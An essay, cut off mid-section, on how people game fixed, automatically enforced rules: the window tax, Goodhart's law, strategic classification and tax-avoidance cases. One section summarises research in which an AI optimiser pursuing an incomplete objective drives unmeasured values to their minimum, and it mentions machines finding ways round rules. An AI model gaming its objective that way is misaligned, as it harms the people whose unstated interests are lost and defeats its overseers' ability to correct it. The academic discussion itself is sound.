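# How people game fixed rules that are enforced automatically

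## What fixed rules are and how they can fail without being broken

People game a rule when they meet its wording, or the test that officials use to check compliance, in a way that defeats its purpose, the result its makers wanted. Gaming is common in tax, banking and product testing, and lawmakers usually respond by rewriting the rule. With a fixed rule they can't, because nobody has the power to amend its text or its tests. Some religious prohibitions come close to being fixed in this way, and so do some agreements written as software that runs with nobody in charge. Whether such rules must lose their effect over time, even if whoever enforces them does so perfectly and never changes, depends a lot on the governed, the people and organisations whose conduct the rule is meant to direct.

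### The window tax

England taxed windows from 1696 to 1851. Officials could count them from the street, whereas an earlier tax on hearths had sent collectors into people's homes. Viscount Duncan, a member of Parliament who campaigned for repeal, told the Commons in 1850 that lawmakers had used windows only as an indicator of a house's value, and the house as a guide to its owner's property (Hansard, *House Of Commons*, the parliamentary record for that day).

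Under the window tax schedule that Parliament adopted in 1747, the occupier of a house with fewer than ten windows paid nothing. The rate was sixpence per window for a house with 10 to 14 windows, ninepence for 15 to 19, and a shilling (twelve pence) for 20 or more. Each rate applied to every window in the house, so the tenth window cost the occupier five shillings a year, at a time when the average income was a little under £20.

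In *The Window Tax*, Oates and Schwab (2015) collected tax records from 1747 to 1757 for 496 houses, most of them in the market town of Ludlow. The houses cluster at window counts just below each step in the tax. The bills in this table are calculated from the tax rates and leave out a flat duty of two shillings on every house.

| Windows | Yearly window tax | Share of houses |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | 4.2% |
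| 9 | none | 18.8% |
| 10 | 5s | 4.2% |
| 13 | 6s 6d | 6.0% |
| 14 | 7s | 17.7% |
| 15 | 11s 3d | 1.6% |
| 18 | 13s 6d | 3.4% |
| 19 | 14s 3d | 6.5% |
| 20 | 20s | 1.0% |

In 1761 Parliament lowered the first step of the window tax to eight windows. Among 170 houses from the next few years, 27.4 per cent had exactly seven windows, compared with 3.0 per cent in the earlier sample. The later houses were in Wiltshire and Hampshire, so local building habits may explain some of the difference, but they can hardly explain why so many more houses had seven windows than six (5.1 per cent) or eight (2.9 per cent).

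Householders responded to the tax in several ways, only some of which count as gaming. A family that builds a house with twelve windows instead of sixteen because windows now cost more is responding to a price in the ordinary way, like someone who buys less beer when the duty goes up.

Avoidance means lawfully arranging one's affairs to reduce an obligation. HMRC, the British tax authority, says in *Tax gaps* that avoidance keeps within the letter of the law but not its spirit. Evasion means breaking the rule and hiding the breach. Some householders evaded the window tax by camouflaging their windows until the collector had gone, and others bribed the assessor. Sometimes the line between avoidance and evasion is clear only afterwards. According to Tax Policy Associates, a British think tank, a taxpayer who honestly believes in a clever scheme and then loses in court owes the tax and interest,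 while someone who knows that tax is due and dishonestly fails to pay it has committed a crime.

Gaming a rule overlaps with avoiding it, but gaming also undermines the rule's purpose. A smoker who quits to escape tobacco duty avoids the tax but isn't gaming it, because quitting is what a health minister would want. Gaming requires a loophole, which is a gap between a rule's wording and its purpose that someone can use while complying. The window tax exempted granaries and many business premises, and Oates and Schwab report that families put a few sacks of grain in a room to disguise living quarters. If the law had treated any room with grain in it as a granary, this would have been a small case of regulatory arbitrage, which means getting the same economic result under a legal category, regulator or country with lighter rules. Since people went on living in the rooms, it looks more like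 evasion.

Lobbying is an attempt to change the rule itself. Medical officers petitioned Parliament against the window tax in 1846, and Irish members had earlier pressed the Chancellor of the Exchequer to exempt Ireland. When a rule is fixed, nobody can amend it, so there is no one to lobby.

A bricked-up window can be an ordinary choice, gaming or evasion, depending on what the tax was for and what the owner does next. The household really has given up the light, so this is an ordinary decision about what to buy. But the tax was supposed to follow property, and the owner is no poorer for having fewer windows. Judged by that purpose, bricking up the window is gaming, and the window count has become a bad measure because people knew that assessors used it to judge them, a failure called adversarial Goodhart. If the owner plans to reopen the window once the assessor has left, bricking it up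 is evasion. From 1747, reopening a window without telling the surveyor carried a fine of 20 shillings. Parliament used these terms loosely. In the preamble to the 1747 Act, which Hansard quotes, it complained of people "frequently stopping up windows in their dwelling houses, in order to evade payment", although until then there had been no penalty for stopping them up.

Parliament changed the window tax repeatedly, so it is poor evidence on whether gaming grows when a rule stays fixed. The 1747 changes seem to have cut evasion considerably. By Duncan's figures, 508,516 houses paid the tax in 1708 and only 473,000 in 1849, though the number of houses in Great Britain had more than tripled. But exemptions had multiplied in the meantime and the threshold had moved. His figures are also unreliable. In the 1848 debate, recorded in Hansard's *The Window Duties*, he put the count for 1784 at 413,515,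 and two years later he put it at 495,400.

### Why wording and purpose come apart

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known account of why no drafter can foresee everything. General words have clear cases and doubtful ones, a feature of rules that Hart (1961) called "open texture" in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but the word alone does not settle whether the ban covers bicycles, aeroplanes or roller skates. Taxpayers had the same trouble with the word "window". One Cambridge professor paid tax on a hole in the wall of his coal cellar, and Duncan challenged the Chancellor to tell the public what a window was.

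Hart thought longer definitions would not have solved this problem, because lawmakers do not know what combinations of facts will arise, and their aims are therefore partly unsettled too. Until somebody brings an electric toy car to the park, for example, the makers of the park rule have not decided how much quiet they would give up for a child's pleasure. Lawmakers can leave such choices for later by using a standard, a test in general terms such as "reasonable" whose meaning a judge works out when a case arises. Or they can fix the meaning of the words in advance, and then they decide future cases without knowing their facts. Hart warned that a rigid classification will end up in conflict with the aims behind the rule.

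A fixed rule is frozen in this sense when it has a faithful enforcer, meaning a person or machine that applies the rule exactly as written and always in the same way. Hart thought freezing does more damage to some rules than to others. A rule against killing works well with a few stated exceptions, because few circumstances would change how people see the act.

Open texture concerns doubtful cases, but much gaming involves no doubt. Nobody disputed how many windows a house had. *Rules and the Rule of Law*, by the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer (1991), gives a more useful account of clear cases. It describes a rule as a generalisation that stands in for some justification and fits it imperfectly. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it stops some careful fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. A restaurant's "no dogs"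 rule covers too much when it shuts out a well-behaved guide dog, and too little when it lets in a bear or a pig. Someone who treats the rule as a rule of thumb will admit the guide dog and turn away the pig, while someone who treats it as binding will follow its words in both cases. Schauer counts it as a rule only if people treat it as binding. Gamers exploit the cases where a rule covers too little, such as the pig.

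Another philosopher, Lon Fuller, denied that a rule's words can be separated so neatly from its purpose. Suppose some patriots want to mount a military truck, in working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Fuller held that nobody can tell whether the ban on vehicles applies to it without asking what the ban is for. If that is always true, then applying a rule "exactly as written" already includes applying its purpose, and there is much less for a gamer to exploit. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, replies that the example works only because a truck is plainly a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies instead, nobody would have seen a problem. The reply seems right, and it shows that a rule's wording often settles a case without any appeal to its purpose, and that the result can be a bad one.

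Companies and their lawyers have become skilled at creative compliance, a term from the work of the sociologist Doreen McBarnet for staying outside a rule's words while keeping the substance that the rule was aimed at. Meers, Halliday and Tomlinson (2021), in *Creative Non-compliance*, found people doing the reverse during the British Covid lockdown of 2020. Of the 47 people they interviewed from their online focus groups, 38 admitted breaking a restriction, and most of those argued that they had kept to its spirit. One young woman had gone for a walk with her father, who lived alone, before the rules allowed it, but they stayed outdoors and two metres apart. A man of 61 compared his own breaches to driving at eighty or ninety miles an hour on an empty motorway. Several were still angry at a senior government adviser who had driven more than 200 miles to a family property and then, as they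 saw it, used the small print to excuse himself.

The participants came through Facebook advertisements and are not a representative sample of the country. Meers and colleagues also recorded people's justifications, not whether their conduct was safe, and people judging their own case have an obvious motive to conclude that they respected the rule's purpose. Still, the walk with the father is a fair example of a rule covering too much. Someone enforcing the rule as written would have to penalise her and let off anyone whose riskier outing fit an exception.

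### Fixed text, automatic enforcement and an enforcer that does not drift

A rule that runs by itself can have three separate properties: nobody can change its text, its enforcement is automatic, and its enforcer does not drift. People who write about such rules often treat these properties as one. Enforcer drift is a gradual change in the enforcer's goals or in how it interprets the rule. It is different from a change in how the people under the rule behave, but the two can look alike from outside because either can leave a rule in force that no longer serves its purpose.

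Each property can occur without the other two. Schauer notes that umpires in baseball's American and National Leagues used to call strikes differently, although both worked from the same words in the same rule book, and the practice kept shifting. The sport could have amended those words, but the umpires would have behaved the same way if it couldn't. A bank's fraud filter is automatic, yet the bank can rewrite its policy on any day, and each retraining may change what the filter blocks. In another of Schauer's examples, a conscientious police officer enforcing a 55-mile-an-hour limit has no authority to pick a different speed or to excuse a driver who exceeds it. Her enforcement may be perfectly steady even though the legislature can change the limit tomorrow.

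Tax officials also changed how they applied the window tax without any change to the wording of the law. An Act of 1834 let householders who were "duly assessed" open extra windows free of duty, and many did. In 1841, when the government was short of money, officials decided that many of them had never been duly assessed. The number of houses paying rose from 394,036 to 450,913 in a year, according to the figures Duncan gave in Hansard, and revenue rose by £262,378. A 10 per cent surcharge introduced at the same time could account for about half of the extra revenue, but not for the extra houses. Duncan called the reassessment a breach of public faith, though the officials might have answered that they were finally reading the Act correctly.

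### The argument that fixed rules must fail

The case against fixed rules assumes that the text cannot change and that the enforcer applies it faithfully, so failures cannot be blamed on changes in the wording or enforcement. The enforcer could be a machine or a sufficiently disciplined official.

1. Every rule leaves gaps between its wording and its purpose.
2. The governed have reason to find those gaps.
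3. What they find spreads and adds up.
4. A fixed rule cannot close the gaps.
5. A faithful enforcer must honour any conduct that fits the wording, including conduct that uses a gap.

Therefore the governed progressively defeat the purpose of a fixed rule, even under perfect enforcement.

A rule is hollowed out when the gap between complying with it and achieving its purpose keeps widening. A rule that loses a tenth of its effect in the first year and nothing afterwards has been gamed, but not hollowed out.

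The claim that all rules leave gaps would be false if even one rule's wording matched its purpose in every case that could arise. Hart said such rules would be possible in a world with a finite number of features, all known in advance. Some small, closed activity might resemble that world.

The claim that people are motivated to search for loopholes in a rule fails when searching isn't worth the effort, or when the people bound by the rule want it to succeed. Good evidence against the claim would be a profitable, widely known loophole that people don't use.

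Discoveries of ways to game a rule might not spread, because finders might keep them secret or a discovery might work only in its finder's circumstances. They might also stop adding up if the supply of new ones runs out. If long records of an unchanged rule showed that losses rose and then stopped rising, that would be strong evidence against the premise that discoveries spread and add up.

People usually close gaps in a rule by amending it. *Problems with Rules* (Sunstein, 1995) lists legitimate revision among the ways to make rules less rigid, and the forum post *Just Make a New Rule* argues that people who live under rules together can generally repair them this way. The post makes an exception for superintelligent machines, because no human could list all the ways round a rule that such a machine might find. A fixed rule by definition can't be amended, and the premise adds that nothing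 else can close its gaps. That would be false if drafters could write a rule that covers arrangements they never imagined, or if something outside the rule, such as another law or the disapproval of neighbours, closed the gaps.

If a rule's text tells the enforcer to disregard arrangements that defeat the rule's purpose, applying it exactly as written means refusing those arrangements, so literal enforcement no longer protects people who game the rule. Literal enforcement would also fail to protect them if Fuller was right that no one can apply a rule's words without considering its purpose.

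## The adversarial form of Goodhart's law

The premise that people governed by a rule have reason to look for gaps in it resembles Goodhart's law, an idea from economics. In the early 1970s many central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each country tended to pick the measure of money whose past relationship with national income, and so with inflation, looked steadiest. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, published his paper in 1976. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account, he calls the sentence a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation.

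Goodhart accepted that the oil shock and inflation of 1973 and 1974 would have upset some of these relationships anyway. But he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. He suggests that people change their behaviour once they have an incentive to meet a target. The authorities also want to show that they have met it, so, unlike a faithful enforcer, they may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation.

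Later versions of the law are blunter. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) quotes wording from 1984 in which the regularity "will collapse". The best-known version, by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that when a measure becomes a target, it "ceases to be a good measure". The argument that fixed rules must fail depends on the blunter wording, but Goodhart's evidence supports only a tendency.

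Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who studied how to evaluate public programmes, reached a similar conclusion about official statistics at about the same time, and arguably earlier. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. In a schools experiment in Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to questions on the final test. The scores stopped measuring what pupils had learned, and the teaching got worse. Campbell also thought Chicago's census figures were more trustworthy than its voting figures because, until recently, no political decisions had depended on the census, even though it had far fewer safeguards.

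### Four ways a measure can fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four failures that people had grouped under the name Goodhart's law. They imagine a regulator that cannot observe its goal directly, so it scores each case on a metric and accepts every case that reaches a threshold.

- Regressional: the metric equals the goal plus noise, so the cases with the highest scores owe some of their score to luck.
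- Extremal: high scores occur in unusual conditions where the old relationship no longer holds, such as winds too strong for the instrument that measures them.
- Causal: the regulator's own action breaks the link, as when someone builds so many windmills on a windy site that they slow the wind.
- Adversarial: other agents, with goals of their own, break the link.

The first three forms can occur without an opponent. If a central bank picks the measure of money with the best past record, that record was probably partly luck, so some of the disappointment Goodhart noticed could have occurred even if nobody had reacted to the targets. Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional failure unavoidable with any inexact metric. It makes a fixed rule less effective than expected from the first day, but doesn't cause the rule to lose effectiveness over time.

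### Who moves first and who knows what

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial failures by whether the regulator gives the agent an incentive. They call the failure adversarial misalignment when the regulator gives none. The regulator chooses a metric for selecting cases, and an agent learns the metric and acts before the selection takes place. The regulator either doesn't know the agent's goal or isn't wary enough of it. The agent can push cases into extreme conditions, increase the noise in the metric, or interfere with whatever connects the metric to the regulator's goal.

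They work out one version of this in algebra and name it after Campbell's law. The regulator's metric is M = G + X, where G is its goal and X is something irrelevant that also raises the score. The agent sees this formula and chooses its own metric, N = A × X, where A is what the agent wants. It favours cases with a high N, and the regulator selects among them using M. If X is negative as often as it is positive, N does not help predict A across the whole population. But the cases that the regulator accepts mostly have a positive X, and among those a high N goes with a high A, so the regulator's selection serves the agent's goal.

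Suppose a university admits students by exam score, which reflects both ability and practice at exams. A tutoring firm that knows how the university will choose wants places for its most loyal customers, so it encourages the ones with the most practice to apply. The university sees good scores and doesn't know that the firm has influenced who applied.

When the regulator does give the agent an incentive, Manheim and Garrabrant call the failure a cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. In a normal cobra effect, the regulator first chooses a metric and attaches a reward to it, so the agent wants a high score in addition to whatever it wanted before. The agent then changes another cause of the score, one that the regulator had not noticed or had assumed would stay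 constant. In the story, that cause was breeding, which the authorities had overlooked.

A non-causal cobra effect begins with the same kind of reward, but the agent picks existing cases that will score well instead of changing what produces the score. Campbell described employment offices that rated their staff by how many people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the clients who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. The staff knew which clients were easy to place, but a manager who looked only at the number of placements did not.

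Most gaming of laws is some form of cobra effect, because a tax, a fine or a licence gives people a reason to care about the test. A householder could escape the window tax by bricking up a tenth window, which changed the count directly, or by choosing a nine-window house over a ten-window one, which only involved selecting between houses. Under a fixed rule, officials must keep using the same metric even if they find out everything people are doing.

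### Whether "adversarial" is too broad

The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful. The other categories have statistical definitions, whereas this one covers anything that an agent with different aims might do. The post gives two examples. One is a tax that takes 10 per cent of incomes up to a threshold and 15 per cent of incomes above it, which gives people near the threshold a bad incentive, much as the window tax did at ten windows. The other is bonuses that encouraged executives at Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, to inflate their earnings statements. Keeping one's income just below the threshold is lawful, while inflating accounts is closer to evasion. A faithful enforcer would punish the second but have to accept the first, so the objection has some force for fixed rules.

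On reflection the post's author decided that the category was worth keeping but needed subdividing. Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had themselves called it less clear than the others. He also argued that every failure involving several agents is at bottom one of the single-agent failures, brought on by conflicting goals or poor coordination. He had attempted a finer division in *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, which covers the following:

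- agents who upset one another's plans by accident
- agents with compatible goals who fail to coordinate
- agents who exploit the gaps in an opponent's understanding
- agents who supply false or filtered evidence
- agents who take over another agent's goals

He wasn't sure that the list was complete.

The category is still worth keeping for a practical reason. A regulator with more data can reduce the error caused by noise, because noise does not react to being measured, but an opponent can study the improved metric and respond to that too. Keeping the metric secret can sometimes defeat an opponent, though it would not reduce the error from noise. A regulator can hardly keep a rule secret, however, if people have to read it in order to obey it.

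### Strategic classification

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) modeled this conflict as a game that they could solve. They wanted tests that would work even when everyone knew the rules, because secret tests leak and outsiders can often infer them from the results. Their opening example is the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school. If a school used that number to decide admissions, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

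The game has two players, the Jury, which makes the test, and the Contestant, who stands for each person taking it.

1. The Jury publishes a test that accepts or rejects people according to their features. It knows how these features vary across the population, what it costs to change them, and who really has the quality it is looking for.
2. The Contestant knows all of this and has also seen the test. Each person changes their features if doing so is worth the cost.
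3. The Jury applies the test to the changed features. Its payoff is the share of people it classifies correctly, judged by their original features.

Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so passing instead of failing is worth 2. A person who would otherwise fail will change if they can pass at a cost of less than 2, and a person who would pass anyway does nothing. In a harder version of the game, the Jury knows the costs but has to learn from examples who has the quality. In both versions, the Jury commits to a test before anyone responds, as the makers of a fixed rule do.

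Suppose 1,000 people apply for a licence. Their true scores run from 0 to 99, with ten people at each score, and the rule's makers want to license the 400 people whose true score is 60 or more. The licence is worth £200 to each applicant, and faking each extra mark costs £20.

If the pass mark is 60, someone with a true score of 55 can fake five marks for £100 and come out £100 ahead. Someone on 51 pays £180 and comes out £20 ahead. Someone on 50 would have to pay exactly what a pass is worth to them, so they don't bother. Everyone from 51 to 59 games the test, and 90 of the 490 people who pass, about 18 per cent, lack the quality it is meant to measure.

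A drafter who foresees this can set the pass mark at 69. Applicants will pay for up to nine extra marks, which is enough for someone on 60 but leaves someone on 59 one mark short, so the right 400 people pass.

| Pass mark | Cost of faking a mark | People who pass | Pass without the quality | Fail despite having it | Total spent on faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | £20 for everyone | 490 | 90 | 0 | £9,000 |
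| 69 | £20 for everyone | 400 | 0 | 0 | £9,000 |
| 69 | £10 for half, £40 for half | 425 | 50 | 25 | £11,500 |

Hardt and colleagues prove that a shifted threshold like this is the best possible test when costs are "separable". In the simplest case, every set of features x has a price g(x), and moving from x to y costs max(0, g(y) − g(x)). Books work this way, since a family with 50 books that wants 100 pays for the other 50. Whether someone gets in then depends only on whether their starting position is close enough in price to the cheapest accepted position, so the Jury loses nothing by accepting every position at that cheapest price or above.

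In the second row of the table, the test makes no mistakes, but 90 people who deserve the licence spend £9,000 faking marks to prove a quality they already have. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) objects more generally that tests designed to account for gaming burden the people who take them, and can burden some more than others.

The correction also depends on what the drafter assumes about the cost of faking. In the third row, half the people at each score can fake marks easily and half cannot. Some unqualified people get licences by faking, and some qualified people miss out because faking is too hard for them. No other pass mark would do better, because every pass mark gives at least 75 people the wrong result. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls separable costs a strong and somewhat unrealistic requirement.

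Hardt and colleagues prove that, for costs in general, even getting close to the best test is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) finds a similar difficulty when the Jury will settle for a locally best test, roughly one that small changes would not improve. These results concern the worst cases, which the drafter of a simple rule may never meet, but a drafter who can't amend the rule has only one attempt at getting it right.

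Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on 7,076 reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They assumed that a spammer could easily change the length of a message but would lose money by removing a web link or phone number. Their method beat a standard classifier once there was even a small amount of gaming, including when they gave it inaccurate estimates of how hard each change was for spammers. But they calculated how spammers would respond instead of observing real ones, so the experiment supports the method if spammers behave as the model assumes, but doesn't test whether they do.

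The model treats every change as fake. But an applicant who raises a score by studying may acquire the quality the licence requires. If studying were the easiest way to gain marks, many of the 90 people counted as wrongly licensed in the first row would deserve their licences, and the rule would be working as intended.

### When a test leaves out something that matters

Applicants for the licence stop once they reach the pass mark. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses an optimiser that keeps going. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but gives a robot a formula that mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The robot gradually moves towards the highest value the formula can take, and nobody changes the formula.

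Their first theorem is that if the process settles down, every attribute missing from the formula ends at its lowest possible level. To prove this, suppose a missing attribute is still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the formula. That would increase the formula's value, so the process has not settled down yet.

It isn't always a disaster when some attributes end at their minimum. In one of their examples, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. The designers tell the robot to pursue only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each, the other two start at 7 each, and none can fall below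 zero. The total rises from 16 to 20 as the robot shifts resources until all four reach 5. It then falls to about 14.1 by the time diversity and well-being reach zero.

The second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited losses. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, the robot will end in a state worse than any level the person names. Given some technical assumptions, the first condition holds if each attribute has diminishing returns, adding less and less value for the resources it uses as its level rises.

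Only some of the assumptions fit a population under a law. Legal tests usually leave out something that matters, and people who spend money on passing a test can't spend it on anything else. A fixed rule also meets the assumption that nobody changes the formula. But people rarely push a measure as far as it will go. The window tax gave a householder with nine windows no reason to brick any of them up. Householders also wanted daylight, whereas the robot optimizes only what is in its formula. And other laws often limit how far the things a rule omits can fall. The theorem probably fits best where a rule rewards every further gain in a measure and competitors drive out anyone who holds back.

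*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works that discuss limiting an AI system's power to optimise. Effort and expense already limit people's power to optimise, though this limit varies.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to make the robot hold constant every attribute the formula omits, so that any gain in the formula is a real gain. They admit this is difficult when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. The other is to let the person revise the formula at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that matter most at that point. They show that this works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts. If the robot may be wasteful, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. The makers of a fixed rule cannot revise it, so they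 would have to protect from the start whatever it omits.

### What the models imply about growth

Hardt and colleagues' game is played only once. If the licensing authority gave the same test a year later to similar applicants with the same costs and knowledge, people with the same scores as before would game it, and the same share of licences would go to the wrong people. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a repeated version in which the rule-maker doesn't know people's costs at first and revises the test as it learns. If the mix of people taking the test stays the same, the rule-maker's results approach those of the one-shot game.

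In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, losses do grow for a time, because the robot works towards its best score gradually. In the website example, they stop growing when diversity and well-being reach zero. If a population had already found its best response to a rule, losses would not grow for this reason.

A fixed rule therefore becomes less effective only if something else changes. Knowledge of a loophole might spread, for example, or gaming might become cheaper. If the cost of faking a mark fell from £20 to £10 for everyone, 500 people would pass the licence test at a pass mark of 69, and 100 of them would lack the quality. Because the pass mark is fixed, nobody could raise it to 79 to keep them out. But the model takes the cost as given and doesn't explain why it would fall.

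## Tax avoidance, creative compliance and regulatory arbitrage

In the licensing model, applicants fake their marks at a fixed price per mark. People who game real laws usually pay lawyers and accountants to rearrange their affairs, and one good design can save them money for years. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) describes a design that some university residences and other institutions found when the British government proposed to charge value added tax (VAT), a sales tax, on household fuel. A residence sold its boilers to a separate company but kept them in the same basement. The company bought the fuel, paid VAT on it and reclaimed the VAT, as a commercial business can. It then sold the residence hot water, which carried no VAT.

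The scheme was tax avoidance, creative compliance and regulatory arbitrage. The residence moved its heating from a taxed legal category, fuel, to an untaxed one, water, but the students still got the same heat from the same boilers.

Tax avoidance, creative compliance and regulatory arbitrage don't always occur together. A worker who pays into a pension to save tax, as lawmakers hoped, avoids tax without creative compliance. Creative compliance occurs in any field of law where people have the motive and the means, including company accounting, where no tax may be at stake. A company can practise regulatory arbitrage by moving to another country, without studying the wording of any definition. Scholars disagree about how much the term "regulatory arbitrage" covers. Murray (2026) warns in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage* that applying it to every kind of legal avoidance encourages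 the belief that all regulation is futile.

### Shifting income, and exploiting the text

Stiglitz (1986) argues in *The General Theory of Tax Avoidance* that three principles underlie most common ways to avoid income tax. The examples come from the American tax code of the early 1980s, when someone in the 50 per cent bracket paid about 20 per cent on long-term capital gains, the profits from selling assets held for a minimum period.

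One way to avoid tax is to shift income to someone taxed at a lower rate. If a parent in the 50 per cent bracket moves $10,000 of investment income into a trust for a child who pays 15 per cent, the family's tax on it falls from $5,000 to $1,500. The saving is limited because each trust also pays higher rates as its income rises. Stiglitz calculated that in 1983 a couple with four children and eight trusts could save at most $90,700, and needed an income of $745,400 to do so. This lowered their average tax rate from 47.9 to 35.7 per cent.

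Taxpayers can also avoid tax by shifting income between tax rates. Suppose an investor in the 50 per cent bracket borrows $10,000 at 10 per cent interest to buy gold, and the gold also rises by 10 per cent. She pays $1,000 in interest and gains $1,000 on the gold, so before tax she has made nothing. But she deducts the interest from her ordinary income, which saves her $500 in tax, and pays only $200 in tax on the capital gain, so she ends up $300 ahead.

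The remaining principle is to shift income into later years. A taxpayer who can put off a $1,000 tax bill for ten years, and who earns 5 per cent in the meantime, needs to set aside only $614 today to pay it. One way to postpone tax was to buy one security and sell short another whose price always moved with it. (Selling short means selling a borrowed security, which makes money if its price falls.) One position gained what the other lost. The investor closed the losing position on 31 December, deducted the loss from that year's income, and took the matching gain on 1 January. The next year she had to do the same on a larger scale, to cover the January gain as well. Congress blocked some of the easier versions in 1981.

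A fourth method, which isn't on Stiglitz's list, relies on a careful reading of the law's text rather than on differences in rates or dates. McBarnet gives an example from British national insurance, a payroll contribution that employers and employees both pay. Financial firms began to pay part of people's salaries as bonuses in shares, which were exempt and which staff could sell at once for cash. The government then extended national insurance to payment in any "traded commodity on a recognised exchange". Firms switched to fine wine, which is easy to price and sell but does not trade on a recognised exchange. If the employer's rate was 10 per cent, paying a £100,000 bonus in wine would save the firm £10,000.

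Many tax loopholes can exist for years without most people using them. Stiglitz shows that if capital markets were perfect, with no trading costs or limits on borrowing, an alert taxpayer could escape all tax on income from capital without taking any risk. Congress had tried to stop people from selling a security for a tax loss and immediately buying it back, but in a perfect market that would hardly matter, because the investor could buy another security with the same pattern of returns. Yet many people did pay tax on their capital income, and some did not even use all the interest deductions that the law plainly allowed. Stiglitz attributes this to imperfect markets and to taxpayers who are less astute than economists assume, and doubts that simple trading costs are enough to explain it.

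A loophole can also cost the government less than its users appear to gain. If a borrower deducts $1,000 of interest and the lender pays tax on the same $1,000 at the same rate, the Treasury loses nothing. Stiglitz also notes that the real interest rate on short-term government debt had averaged under 0.75 per cent since 1950. At that rate, a ten-year delay in paying a $1,000 tax bill costs the government only about $72, provided the sum owed rises with inflation. He concludes that much of the gain from avoidance came from differences between tax rates, and less from delay. A flat tax with a single rate on all income would have removed most of those differences.

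### The Duke of Westminster's gardener

In August 1930 the Duke of Westminster made a deed promising to pay Frank Allman, his gardener for more than twenty-seven years, 38 shillings a week for seven years or until one of them died. Allman would get the money whether or not he went on working. The duke made similar promises to about a hundred employees, including a laundryman and an architect.

Surtax was an extra income tax on the rich. The duke could not deduct his servants' wages from his income for surtax, but he could deduct an annuity, a fixed yearly sum he was legally bound to pay. Allman's 38 shillings a week came to £98 16s a year. If the duke's surtax rate was 25 per cent, paying that sum as an annuity instead of wages saved him about £24 14s a year on one gardener.

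The deed alone would have been expensive, because Allman could have claimed his full wages as well. Lord Atkin, one of the judges, supposed wages of 60 shillings, which would have brought Allman's total to 98. So the duke's solicitors wrote to Allman that nothing in the deed stopped him from claiming full pay for future work, but that they expected him to be content with the 38 shillings plus whatever brought the total up to his old wage. He signed to accept the provision and went on gardening for the same money.

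The tax authorities argued that the 38 shillings were still wages in substance, but the House of Lords, then the final court of appeal, ruled against them by four to one in *Inland Revenue Comrs v Duke of Westminster* (1935). Lord Tomlin stated the principle that made the case famous: "Every man is entitled if he can to order his affairs" so that he owes less tax, and officials cannot make him pay more because they dislike his ingenuity. He held that the substance of a transaction is the legal rights and duties it creates. Allman had a right to the 38 shillings even if he never worked again, so they could not be wages.

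Lord Atkin, who dissented, also accepted that people are free to arrange their affairs, but he disagreed with the other judges about the letter, which he read as a contract. He thought nobody involved had imagined that Allman would draw 98 shillings a week, so Allman must have agreed either to work for 22 shillings or to keep working for 60 and receive 38 of them through the deed. Atkin found it hard to believe that a hundred servants had knowingly agreed to work for a fraction of the going wage, or in some cases for nothing. He therefore held that the 38 shillings were wages. In the case of Detmar Blow, who received £2,000 a year and had no such letter, Atkin sided with the duke.

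The disagreement shows that applying a text "exactly as written" can require a lot of interpretation. Atkin and the majority all claimed to give the documents their legal effect, yet they reached opposite results. Two lower tribunals had found for the tax authorities, and the Court of Appeal had found for the duke. A faithful enforcer would have had to settle what counts as a contract before deciding whether the payments to Allman were "wages".

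The duke also took on a real risk, because if Allman had left the next day, the duke would have owed him up to £691 12s over seven years for no work. Lord Macmillan expected few employers to copy the scheme because of that risk. The court could also have ignored the deeds if the parties had never meant them to take effect and had used them only to disguise wages. British judges narrowed the duke's principle in the 1980s, but Lord Russell's version is close to a rule for faithful enforcers. Under it, whether someone owes tax depends only on the letter of the law, even if the result is harsh or frees someone who clearly falls within the law's spirit.

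### How precise rules supply the material

McBarnet and the legal scholar Christopher Whelan studied the same way of thinking in company accounting by interviewing lawyers, accountants, regulators and business people. McBarnet distinguishes creative compliance from willing obedience, grudging obedience and plain disobedience. A creative complier claims to obey the law and searches it for something to support that claim, such as a gap, an exemption, or a definition precise enough for someone to stay just outside it.

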